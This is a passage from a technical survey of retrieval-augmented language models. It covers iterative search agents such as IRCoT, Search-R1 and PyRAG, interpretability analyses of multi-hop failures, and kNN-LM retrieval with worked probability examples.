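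Copying the evidence first works only if the model can tell at the start what it will need. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to copy text in the middle of their reasoning instead. Whitecross and Rahimi had noticed that small models were much worse at looking up an entry in a long list if they first had to solve a maths problem to learn which entry to look up. The models usually got the maths right, but they often made up the entry's value, even when they were given the correct entry's name and the exact words leading up to the value.

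In RecaLLM, the model produces a special marker to start a quotation. Until it closes the quotation, a program restricts it to tokens that continue an exact stretch of the prompt or of its own earlier output. This prevents copying errors, though the model can still quote something irrelevant. The training examples were at most 10,000 tokens long, yet on RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks, the 7B model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 66.8 to 82.9. On multi-hop questions, however, a version trained without this restriction scored higher, at 70.2 against 62.2. Exact copying matters for looking up numbers and names in a list, but it seems to hurt when the model has to connect facts.

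### What happens inside the model

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, examined the internal computation of Llama 3 8B as it answered multi-hop questions from retrieved passages. For each answer, they built an attribution graph, which maps how much the model's representation of one token contributed to its representation of another, and eventually to the answer. For a well-reasoned answer to the Copsi question, the graph might show a strong link from "York" in one passage to "York" in the other, and from there to "Ouse".

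Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Guo and colleagues replaced these blocks with transcoders, trained substitutes that break the same computation into simpler units. They also fixed the attention pattern (how much each token attends to every other) at its values from the original run. With the attention fixed, the contributions add up, and a program can trace each one to its source.

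The researchers compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones from each of three multi-hop datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue). The graphs behind correct answers had longer chains of influence and more links between tokens, and no single token dominated them. Those behind wrong answers were shallower and more broken up, with much of the flow passing through a few tokens. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, where models typically combine information from different tokens. The graphs of another model, Qwen3 8B, showed similar differences between correct and wrong answers.

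A correlation with correctness doesn't establish that shallow processing causes the errors. In this comparison, Guo and colleagues didn't control for whether the passages contained the needed evidence. If the York article was missing, the graph would be shallow because there was nothing to link to. Answer length could matter too, because more tokens allow longer chains. The graph also takes attention patterns as fixed, so if the model never attended to the York passage, the link would be missing but the graph couldn't explain why the model attended elsewhere.

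A second analysis covered 667 MuSiQue questions whose prompts always contained both supporting and irrelevant passages. In the early layers, correct answers had more flow among the words of the question, while wrong answers had more flow from the question directly to answer words that came from the passages. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model matching the passages to the question's surface wording before working out what the question means.

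They then tried to correct the fault while the model ran. In the lower layers, they multiplied the attention among question words by 1.5 and halved the attention to the passages. In the higher layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the words the model was generating. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. One question asked which character the singer of "May We All" plays in the film *Country Strong*. The model had stopped halfway and named the singer, Tim McGraw, but with the change it went on to name the character, James Canter. The equivalent mistake on the Copsi question would be to answer "York".

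The intervention is better evidence of a cause than the graphs, because Guo and colleagues changed the processing and observed the result. But they made three changes at once and tested them on the same 667 questions they had based them on. Halving the early attention to the passages may have been enough on its own, since some of the passages were distractors. They report how the changes affected accuracy but not the graphs, so it is unclear whether the processing became deeper.

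The same model, reading passages in the same way, produced both the deep and the shallow graphs. So a prompt allows evidence to pass through many steps of processing, even if the model often doesn't process it that way.

### Components that never trained together

In most retrieve-then-generate systems, the retriever is trained to match questions with passages, and the language model is trained separately to predict text without a retriever. Neither is updated when the system gives a wrong answer. Asai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is one reason retrieval has brought only small gains on reasoning tasks. Separate training works well for simple factual questions, because the retriever finds a similar article and the model copies or rephrases the answer. For reasoning tasks, it is still unclear what makes some retrieved texts more helpful than others, so it is hard to say what a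 retriever should be trained to find instead.

One way to supply the missing signal is to train the retriever on feedback from the language model, for example by rewarding passages that make the right answer more probable. But a method that scores passages one at a time would undervalue the York article in the Copsi question. That article doesn't mention Copsi, so it may hardly raise the probability of "Ouse" unless it appears beside the article on Copsi.

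The evidence on training the model and retriever separately is weaker than the evidence on length. BehnamGhader and colleagues compared ATLAS, which was designed to be trained jointly with its retriever, with Flan-T5, which was not. Both had about 250 million parameters and used Contriever. Flan-T5 scored 39.7% on EntailmentBank questions and ATLAS 33.1%. BehnamGhader and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 reasons better because its training included many kinds of task, some with written-out reasoning. Distractors lowered Flan-T5's score by 8.7% and seemed to affect ATLAS less, but ATLAS's score was already lower. At this scale, training in reasoning appears to have helped more than training to work with a retriever.

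RecaLLM more directly supports the idea that a system needs to learn which text it should have used. Its training rewarded the model for quoting the right evidence as well as for answering correctly. When Whitecross and Rahimi removed the evidence reward, the average score across their tasks fell from 71.3 to 65.5, and the score on multi-hop questions from 62.2 to 54.8. However, in RecaLLM one network both chooses the text and reasons over it, so the result may not carry over to a separate retriever, even with joint training.

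### Which of these limits come from the prompt itself?

The York article is hard to find because the query is fixed before the reasoning begins. Putting passages in the prompt doesn't cause this problem, since RETRO would have the same trouble. Better training of the retriever would help with many questions, but its benefit is limited for the Copsi question. To rank the York article highly from the question alone, a retriever would have to determine where Copsi lived, which is the first step of the reasoning.

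Length is more closely tied to the prompt, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, separate some of its causes. One is that models see few very long distances in training, so they handle them badly. More training on long inputs should reduce this problem. Another, which they call softmax crowding, follows from how attention works. The attention that a token gives out always adds up to one, so every extra token in the prompt competes for a share. Suppose that one token of evidence has an attention score of s and each of n other tokens has a score of r. The evidence then receives this share:

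eˢ / (eˢ + n·eʳ)

Keeping half of the attention on the evidence requires a gap between s and r equal to the natural logarithm of n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 other tokens and 10.3 for 30,000. The required gap grows without limit as n increases, but it grows slowly, and a well-trained model could produce a larger gap when necessary. Crowding therefore makes it harder to reason over many passages in a prompt, but it is not a fixed barrier.

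The masking test suggests that training could remove much of the harm from length. Masked tokens receive no attention, so they can't take it away from other tokens, yet Llama and Mistral lost about as much accuracy with masked filler as with visible blank space. Unfamiliar distances between tokens probably caused much of the loss in those two models. The smaller losses of GPT-4o and Gemini also suggest that training could help, but their makers have not published enough about their design to show that training is the reason.

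Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the prompt short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) hypothesizes that a model which fails in a long context still reasons reliably in a short one, and proposes condensing the context before the model's reasoning deteriorates. Condensing retrieved text brings back the problem of selection, because the model has to decide which passages to keep before it has finished reasoning about them.

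## Does searching again between reasoning steps remove the limit?

The Copsi question comes from HotpotQA, which supplies ten candidate documents for each question, only two of them relevant. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how a system goes wrong when it compares each document with the question separately. One of the irrelevant documents, about a publishing house in Reading called Two Rivers Press, shares the words "two rivers" with the question. A version of the paper's system that scored documents one by one chose that document, while the full system scored documents in pairs and chose the articles on Copsi and York.

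Fixing the query before the model knows the intermediate fact is a problem mainly for bridge questions, where one document names the thing to look up next. On these, separate scoring scored 68.6 against 87.3 for pairs, on a 0–100 scale that penalises both missed and unnecessary documents. On comparison questions, it did slightly better than pairs, at 92.9 against 91.1. A question asking which of two people is older names both, so a system can look each of them up straight away.

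Ten documents make only 45 pairs, but the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues searched make about 220 trillion. Searching twice takes much less computation than searching all those pairs. *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (2025) shows an agent starting on the Copsi question this way. Its first query was just "Copsi". The passage it retrieved mentions Orkney, Sandwich, Stamford Bridge, Hastings and Barking as well as York, and the agent correctly wrote that Copsi had lived in York. The agent can then search for which rivers meet at York, and the article on York opens with the answer. If the agent had picked Barking, it would have looked up the wrong town in the second search, and its answer might have seemed just as well supported.

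### Reason, search, read, continue

Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this loop, IRCoT, in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. IRCoT started with an ordinary search, using the question as the query. The model read the results and wrote one sentence of reasoning. A program used that sentence as the next query and added the new paragraphs to the prompt, and the model wrote its next sentence. The loop ended when the model wrote "answer is:" or after eight steps. A sentence of reasoning is a rather imprecise query. For example, "William sent Copsi back to York" would find text about York, but also more about William.

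FLARE, described in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), adds a test of whether to search. The model drafts its next sentence, and if it gives any word a low probability, the system searches with the draft and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. This avoids searches for facts the model can already supply, but the system doesn't search when the model gives high probability to every word of a false sentence.

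Khot and colleagues compared their loop with a single search on 500 test questions from each of four multi-hop datasets. Both methods used BM25 and could collect at most 15 paragraphs, so the loop couldn't score higher simply by gathering more text. The single search used whichever number of paragraphs had worked best on a separate set of questions. The table gives the gain from repeated search, in points. Recall is the share of the needed paragraphs that the search found, and the answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

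| Dataset | GPT-3, recall | GPT-3, answers | Flan-T5 11B, recall | Flan-T5 11B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | none | 10.2 | 2.5 |

When searching between reasoning steps, a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters even outperformed GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, limited to one search. On the IIRC dataset, however, repeated searching found far more of the needed paragraphs for GPT-3 but did not improve its answers. Khot and colleagues suspect that the facts were already stored in GPT-3's parameters, since it scored about as well with no retrieval.

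After the loop finished, a separate run of the model answered the question from all the collected paragraphs. Khot and colleagues also tried taking the answer directly from the reasoning written during the search, but this worked less well. So IRCoT is a better way of choosing passages for an ordinary prompt.

### Training a model to search

IRCoT relies on a model following the loop from a few examples in its prompt, and small models may not do this well. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared IRCoT with a single search on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same retriever and number of passages per search. Across seven datasets, IRCoT answered 23.9% of questions correctly and the single search 30.4%. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, retriever and version of Wikipedia, but found that IRCoT did better than a single search. Its IRCoT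 score on HotpotQA was 32.7%, compared with 13.3% in *Search-R1*. Shi and colleagues retrieved five passages at a time instead of three, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from how each team wrote the prompts and ran the loop.

Search-R1 trains the model to run the loop itself. The model reasons in writing and, when it needs a fact, writes a query between two special markers. A program then pauses the model, runs the search, appends the three best passages to the text and lets the model continue. The model can search again or give its answer. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying many questions and becoming more likely to repeat what succeeded. It is rewarded only when its final answer exactly matches the reference, so nobody has to write examples of good searches. Training skips the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. Including them lowered the average score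 from 43.1% to 34.3%.

That 43.1% is well above the 30.4% for a single search, but the single-search model had no training on the task. Shi and colleagues also report scores for a single-search system trained by reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effect of training from that of repeated search. On four multi-hop datasets, the untrained single-search system averages 17.1%, the trained one 27.3%, and the version of Search-R1 that started from the same model 32.5%. By this comparison, training accounts for about 10 of the 15 points gained and repeated search for about 5. The split is rough because the Search-R1 scores are identical to those in Jin and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from that paper's experiments, which used fewer passages per search.

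Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't reliably teach it to search. Jin and colleagues' model searched more as training went on, but *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) cites a training log in which another agent was making no valid searches by the end. The trained 7-billion-parameter agents in that study averaged between 1.7 and 3.2 searches per question.

By 2026 this way of working had spread well beyond small research models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes agents from earlier systems by who controls the search. The designer of a pipeline such as IRCoT fixes the sequence of steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model decides whether to search, what for and how often. Benchmarks have also become harder. *T-Search* (2026) describes an open search agent for questions that never name the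 thing to look up, and the agent must also reject documents that look relevant but aren't. It searches over several rounds and returns a ranked list of extracts, each with a one-line reason. Another model then answers from the list.

### Questions as programs

When a model keeps its reasoning in ordinary prose, a query can drift away from what the question asked. Shi and colleagues give the example of a question about the age of John William Henry II, for which a search agent looks up Henry II of England. Their system, PyRAG, turns the question into a short Python program instead. One model splits the question into simple sub-questions, and a second, specialised in code, writes a program that answers them in order. The program has two main operations. One retrieves passages for a query, and the other has a language model answer a question from given passages. A program for the Copsi question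 could look like this:

```
q1 = "Where did Copsi live as earl of Northumbria?"
town = answer(q1, retrieve(q1))
q2 = f"Which two rivers meet at {town}?"
rivers = answer(q2, retrieve(q2))
final_answer = answer(f"Given: Copsi lived in {town}, where "
    f"these rivers meet: {rivers}. Answer the question: "
    "In the town where Copsi lived, which two rivers meet?")
```

The program stores "York" under the name `town` and inserts it into the second query. In the last step, the model gets the question and the facts found so far, but no passages. If an intermediate answer is "unknown", the system repeats that step with ten passages instead of five. If the program crashes, the code model receives the error message and writes a corrected version. Python can also do arithmetic. To find how old Virginia Bruce was when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring*, one program retrieved the years 1939 and 1910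 and subtracted 1910 from 1939.

With 7B models and no extra training, PyRAG answered 30.8% of questions correctly across five datasets, compared with 19.0% for a single search, 24.7% for IRCoT and 26.2% for the best other looping method. After reinforcement learning, its advantage over ordinary search agents nearly disappeared. It averaged 39.2% on four datasets, against 38.9% for *ReSearch* (2025), a model trained to search by reinforcement learning without examples of reasoning. Programs seem to help most when the model hasn't learned to keep track of its own searches.

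Shi and colleagues then sorted 100 of PyRAG's wrong answers on HotpotQA by cause. In about half, the retriever had failed to find the evidence. In the next largest group, a doubtful intermediate answer led to errors in later steps, and in the third largest, the model declined to give a final answer. Faulty programs caused only about 5%. One caption in the paper attributes about 95% of failures to the answering model, but that figure seems to include everything except program errors, even cases where the retriever missed the evidence.

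Because the program records every step, the failures are easy to trace. One question asked for the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. The model found the locality but answered "unknown" for the city, and the program put that word into its next query as if it were a place name. The search for the population of "unknown" led to the answer 12,790, but the correct answer was 35,124.

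On another question, the model had to say which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers. The program had correctly stored "no" for Roth and "yes" for Childers. The model had both facts in a short prompt but combined them wrongly and answered "Neither". Shi and colleagues list the answering model's trouble using retrieved passages and combining facts across steps as the main weakness after retrieval. Their reinforcement learning reduced this weakness but did not remove it.

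### The passages still go into a prompt

*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) defines a tool as an external module whose output goes into the model's context. Every system above uses search as such a tool. The reasoning determines when the system searches and what it searches for, but the retrieved text still enters through the prompt, and the model reads it with the same layers and attention as before. In a loop like Search-R1's, each search also makes the prompt longer, which can itself lower accuracy. These systems have to write their queries in words, whereas some other designs search with the model's hidden state.

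PyRAG changes how the model reads somewhat more than the others do, because it gives the model a few passages and a simple question at a time. On the Copsi question, attention would never have to connect the two articles, since the program passes "York" from one step to the next. This works when the intermediate result fits into a short phrase. It would be much harder for the derivations in DeR2, where models often failed even with the needed concepts written out, and another search would have added nothing.

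One study seems to suggest that repeated search improves the reading too. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions. The models averaged 37.2% without any text, 69.1% when given the exact paragraphs each question was written from, and 80.9% when they instead had to search for themselves, up to five times. It is surprising that searching beat having the right paragraphs from the start, especially since those paragraphs came to only about 750 tokens for the longest questions.

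Most of the search loop's advantage came from writing out the reasoning. Some models gave only an answer when the paragraphs were supplied, but the search loop made them write partial answers along the way. Astaraki and colleagues therefore asked three of the models to reason step by step over the supplied paragraphs. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, close to its 82.0% with searching. For all three models, written reasoning closed about four-fifths of the gap. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 to 4 points to taking in the evidence in stages. That is plausible, but the loop could also retrieve up to 50 passages from the whole collection, and some may have stated the answer more clearly than the supplied paragraphs.

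The same study shows that models with repeated search still have trouble using what they find. In 87.3% of the wrong answers, the correct name or claim was somewhere in the retrieved text. That figure overstates the problem, because a passage can mention the right compound without showing that it is the answer. A stricter count, which requires the search to have covered every step of the reasoning, gives 58.6%. Finding the evidence still mattered. On questions the models couldn't answer unaided, they averaged 77.9% when the search had covered every step and 49.2% when it had missed one.

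### The cost of extra searches

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, limited six models to one, two or three searches, or let them search freely within a limit of 16,000 tokens. Each search returned five passages. Averaged over the six models, their results give these percentages of correct answers:

| Dataset | One search | Two | Three | No limit on searches |
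|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59 | 68 | 72 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 56 | 71 | 75 | 75 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17 | 25 | 28 | 34 |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that the gains level off after about three searches. That fits HotpotQA, where most questions need two articles, but the models kept improving on the other two datasets. A single document often answers a TriviaQA question, so extra searches there must help mainly by giving the model another try after a bad query. Some of the gain on multi-hop questions probably comes from this too. The models also had more text to read after each search, unlike in Khot and colleagues' comparison. McCleary and Ghawaly didn't test an ordinary system that retrieves once and then answers.

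Stopping a search agent after one round is a poor substitute for that test. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), Search-R1 scores 9.8% on HotpotQA with one round and 32.4% with two. But Jin and colleagues' untrained 7B model reached 29.9% with one ordinary search, so the 9.8% mostly reflects how badly the agent performs when stopped early.

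Each search adds delay, because the system can't write the second query until the model has read the first results. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier work on the Adaptive-RAG system, in which retrieving in several steps was the most accurate option but several times slower than the alternatives. PyRAG averaged 3.7 language model calls per HotpotQA question, compared with one for a single search, and reinforcement learning reduced the average to 3.1. In the chemistry study, GPT-5 wrote an average of 713 tokens per question when given the right paragraphs and 5,593 when it searched, not counting the passages it had to read.

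A better retriever can reduce the number of searches an agent needs. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a retriever trained specifically for search agents, which reduced searches by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA compared with an earlier retriever. Agents could also search less by stopping at the right time, but stopping too early is a worse mistake than stopping too late. When the chemistry models stopped before they had enough evidence, their accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 74.2% when they stopped at the right point. Searching for longer than necessary used extra time and tokens, but accuracy was still 73.2%.

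## How does a kNN-LM retrieve at every token?

The kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues can search before every token because its query is the hidden state that the base model computes anyway. A search agent has to stop and write a query first.

### Building the datastore

To build the datastore, the base model runs once over a corpus. At each token, a program saves two things: the hidden state for the text before the token (the key) and the token itself (the value). If the corpus contains "Dickens is the author of Oliver Twist", one entry pairs the hidden state for "Dickens is the author of" with "Oliver". The next entry pairs the hidden state for "Dickens is the author of Oliver" with "Twist". In symbols:

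datastore = {(f(cᵢ), wᵢ) : i = 1, …, N}

Here N is the number of tokens in the corpus, wᵢ is the i-th token, cᵢ is the text before it, and f is the function that turns a text into a hidden state.

The main experiments used a base model with 247 million parameters and a datastore built from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. The base model had trained on the same articles, so the datastore contained no text that was new to it. A datastore can also use a different corpus, such as a collection of books for a model trained on Wikipedia. Each key is a list of 1,024 numbers, which the model computed with at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text, so it reflects much more than the current sentence.

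The method relies on similar contexts having similar hidden states. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that any English speaker expects the same words after "Dickens wrote" as after "Dickens is the author of", even without knowing any of the titles. The base model only has to give the two contexts similar hidden states, and the datastore supplies the titles.

### From distances to probabilities

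When the system is in use, the base model processes the text so far, x. This gives a hidden state f(x) and a probability pₗₘ(y | x) for every token y in the vocabulary. A program then finds the k entries whose keys are nearest to f(x). The distance to neighbour i is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers:

dᵢ = ‖f(cᵢ) − f(x)‖²

Each neighbour gets a weight of e^(−dᵢ), so its influence falls quickly with distance. The program adds up the weights of neighbours that have the same token and divides by the total:

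pₖₙₙ(y | x) = Σᵢ 1[wᵢ = y] · e^(−dᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(−dᵢ)

Both sums run over the k neighbours. The term 1[wᵢ = y] equals 1 if the neighbour's token is y and 0 if it isn't. The last step mixes these probabilities with the base model's, using the interpolation weight λ, a number between 0 and 1:

p(y | x) = λ · pₖₙₙ(y | x) + (1 − λ) · pₗₘ(y | x)

Suppose that the text so far is "Dickens is the author of" and the search returns three neighbours:

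| Neighbour's token | Distance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| Bleak | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| Oliver | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The two entries for "Oliver" add up to 0.755, and "Bleak" (for *Bleak House*) gets 0.245. Suppose also that the base model gives "Oliver" a probability of 0.10, "Bleak" 0.05 and "many" 0.40, since the sentence could go on to say "many novels". Mixing gives these results for two values of λ:

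| Token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Mixed, λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver | 0.10 | 0.755 | 0.264 | 0.526 |
| Bleak | 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.099 | 0.177 |
| many | 0.40 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.140 |

With λ at 0.25, "Oliver" becomes more than twice as likely, but "many" is still the most likely next word. "Oliver" overtakes it once λ passes about 0.28.

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes that a token gains from the mixture only if its neighbour probability is higher than its base probability, whatever the value of λ. This follows from the mixture formula, which changes a token's probability by λ · (pₖₙₙ − pₗₘ). A token that none of the neighbours has, such as "many", always loses the fraction λ of its probability.

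Real searches return many more neighbours, but one of them can still receive almost all the weight. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a text about a rugby tour by a New Zealand team, the Natives, breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development", which the base model gave a probability of 0.124. The nearest entry received 99.8% of the weight. It came from a passage about the team's captain, Joseph Warbrick, that included the words "had a lasting impact on the development". Another entry, from a passage about a sports club that "made a big impact on the district", received 0.012%. A difference of only about 9 in squared distance produces that gap. With λ at 0.25, the final probability of "development" would be about 0.34.

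When no entry is that close, the weight spreads across several entries. In an example about an opera by Bizet, the entries for "Carmen" had 62% of the weight in total, including two with 36% and 7%, and an entry for "opera" had 9%.

### What the settings do

A transformer computes several vectors for each token, and the choice of key matters a great deal. Khandelwal and colleagues compared vectors from three points in the last layer, before and after normalisation, a step that rescales a vector's numbers to a standard range. Without a datastore, perplexity on the validation text (held-out text for choosing settings) was 17.96. With one, it was:

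| Vector used as the key | Not normalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the attention | 17.14 | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 17.06 | 16.06 |
| Output of the layer | 17.07 | 17.01 |

Every choice of key helped, but the normalised input to the feed-forward block helped about twice as much as the layer's output, which is the vector the base model predicts from. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that attention does more to represent the text, while the feed-forward block concentrates on predicting the next word. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) reports the same preference with another base model. Its perplexity fell from 21.75 to 19.17 with keys taken before the feed-forward block, but only to 20.73 with keys taken after it. The measure of similarity mattered much less. Replacing squared distance with the inner product, which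 multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, changed the lower perplexity by less than 0.1.

The number of neighbours has diminishing returns. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured perplexity for four values of k and tuned λ separately for each. *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation* (Zhong, Lei and Chen, 2022) reports how often at least one neighbour had the right next token, for the same four values and the same validation text:

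| Neighbours (k) | Best λ | Perplexity | Right token among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 17.10 | 26% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 16.66 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16.31 | 70% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 87% |

The last column comes from a much smaller base model, with 7 million parameters, so the 247-million model probably found the right token more often. Even so, the column helps explain the others. A single neighbour gives its token a probability of 1, and that token is usually wrong, so the system can give it only a very small λ. Yet this one neighbour accounts for almost half of the total improvement.

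The neighbours can't replace the base model, because sometimes even 1,024 of them don't include the right token. Used alone, they would then give that token a probability of zero, and as Xu and colleagues point out, this makes the perplexity infinite.

The best λ depends on how well the datastore suits the text. On WikiText-103, Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best. When they gave a Wikipedia-trained model a datastore of books and tested it on books, the best value was 0.65, because the base model's predictions were much less reliable there. The best λ also rose as the datastore grew.

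For most tokens, the mixture lowers the probability of the correct token. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) compared the probabilities that the neighbours and the base model gave each correct token in the WikiText-103 validation text. The neighbours' probability was at least as high as the base model's for only 39% of tokens. Perplexity still improves because the losses are limited and the gains can be large. With λ at 0.25, a correct token keeps at least three quarters of its base probability, while the probability of "development" in the rugby example nearly triples.

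The neighbours' probabilities can also be too concentrated or too spread out. A temperature τ corrects this by changing each weight to e^(−dᵢ/τ). In the Dickens example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the neighbours' probability for "Oliver" from 0.755 to 0.883. A very high temperature lowers it towards two thirds, the value it would have if each neighbour counted equally. Khandelwal and colleagues used no temperature, which is the same as setting it to 1. Xu and colleagues found that 1 was close to the best value for that setup, but that tuning the temperature lowered perplexity by up to 3.7% in other setups.

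Comparing f(x) with all 103 million keys at every token would take too long, so the search is approximate. A library called FAISS groups the keys into 4,096 clusters, compresses each key to 64 bytes, and searches only the 32 clusters closest to f(x). It can therefore miss some of the nearest neighbours, and the distances it returns are slightly wrong. Khandelwal and colleagues recomputed the distances with the full keys, which improved perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06.

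Xu and colleagues at first found the opposite. Recomputing the distances worsened their perplexity from 19.17 to 19.67, and an exact search worsened it slightly more, to 19.74. Temperature explains part of the disagreement. Once they tuned the temperature, accurate distances helped with the full datastore, but exact search still did slightly worse than approximate search. They suspect that an imprecise search keeps the system from relying too heavily on details of text the base model has already trained on.

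These settings carry over to larger models with some adjustment. Geng and colleagues built kNN-LMs on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using keys of 4,096 numbers and 1,600 or 2,048 neighbours. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.3 and temperatures from 1 to 10, and for each datastore kept the combination that gave the lowest perplexity.

### Votes without reading

The model never reads the neighbours' passages, so each passage affects the prediction only through the distance between its key and f(x), which sets the weight given to its token. Xu and colleagues compare the datastore to a very large output layer. To predict the next token, an ordinary language model ends by comparing its final vector with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities. The datastore adds another vector for each time a token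 occurs in the corpus, which averaged about 5,000 vectors per vocabulary token in their setup.

This lets a kNN-LM draw on far more text than a prompt could hold. The 1,024 neighbours in Khandelwal and colleagues' system each have at least 1,536 tokens of context. If none of these contexts overlapped, putting them all in a prompt would take more than 1.5 million tokens.

However, retrieval in a kNN-LM can't combine information from different neighbours, as a model can with passages in its prompt. Two neighbours' weights are added together only if they store the same token, even if their passages contain two halves of an answer. The text after the stored token has no effect either, because the key represents only the text before it. An entry for "Oliver" adds weight to "Oliver" whether its passage continues with "Twist" or "Goldsmith".

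The hidden states also keep no record of which neighbours were retrieved or how they voted. If "Oliver" wins the vote, the system adds it to the text, and the base model processes it like any other token. The next search starts again from the new hidden state. In a perplexity test, retrieval has even less effect on later steps, because the next token always comes from the test text, regardless of the vote.

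### Adjusting λ to the query

A fixed λ gives the neighbours the same influence whether they are nearly identical to the current context or barely related to it. Researchers have tried setting λ separately for each prediction, either before or after the search.

He and colleagues trained a small network to choose λ, the weight given to the neighbours, before each search. Its inputs were the hidden state, the base model's confidence, and counts of how common the last few words are and how many different words follow them. They trained it on most of the validation text because the datastore contains the base model's training text, so the best match for any training passage would be the passage itself. The system then skipped the half of searches where the network gave the neighbours the least weight, with almost no change in perplexity (16.67 compared with 16.65).

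That network has to choose λ without knowing whether the search will find anything useful. Drozdov and colleagues instead chose λ after the search, using the distance to the nearest neighbour. They sorted the validation predictions by this distance, divided them into 32 groups of equal size, and tuned λ for each group. This method has to search at every token. It lowered perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50 on the WikiText-103 test set, but only from 43.93 to 43.58 on a collection of books, where close matches are rarer.

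### Training the model for retrieval

The base model of a kNN-LM learned its hidden states by predicting words, and nothing in its training rewarded it for placing contexts with the same next word close together. Zhong and colleagues added that reward in a training method called TRIME. During training, the model predicts the next token w after a context c from two kinds of evidence:

P(w | c) ∝ exp(e(w) · f(c)) + Σⱼ 1[xⱼ = w] · exp(sim(g(c), g(cⱼ)))

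In the first term, which is the ordinary one, e(w) is the model's stored vector for token w and f(c) is its final vector for the context. The second term uses other tokens xⱼ in the same training batch, each with its context cⱼ, as a small datastore. The function g computes a context's key vector, and sim measures how similar two keys are. To make the correct token more likely, training moves the current context's key closer to the keys of contexts that continue with the same token. It adjusts both keys in each comparison, which would be impractical with a datastore of 100 million entries.

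A batch is tiny compared with a full datastore, so its contents matter. Zhong and colleagues used BM25 to fill each batch with text segments that share many words, because these resemble the neighbours a real search would return. They also hid the earlier tokens of the current segment from the second term 90% of the time, because otherwise the model relied on those tokens and learned little from the other segments. With the 7-million-parameter model, leaving out BM25 raised perplexity from 41.5 to 45.7, and never hiding the earlier tokens raised it to 54.3.

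With the larger model, TRIME reached a test perplexity of 15.41, compared with 16.23 for a kNN-LM that could also retrieve from earlier in the same document. Both used the approximate distances from FAISS. With accurate distances the gap halved, to 15.37 against 15.79. Drozdov and colleagues reached 15.50 without retraining, also using accurate distances. TRIME's formula above has no λ, but with a large datastore the system did better when Zhong and colleagues mixed in the neighbours' probabilities a second time, with a tuned λ.

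### Retrieving whole phrases

A kNN-LM needs several searches to produce a name that spans several tokens. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes NPM, a model that retrieves the whole phrase at once. NPM has no fixed output vocabulary and no λ, so every answer comes from the corpus.

NPM fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Given "Hagios Demetrios is located in" followed by a blank, it computes one vector for the start of the missing phrase and one for its end, then searches the corpus for the closest start and end tokens. It finds "Thessaloniki", a four-token name, in a passage about the church. The matching words are about Saint Demetrius being the patron saint of Thessaloniki, not about where the church stands, so NPM chose a phrase that fits the blank without checking that the passage supports it.

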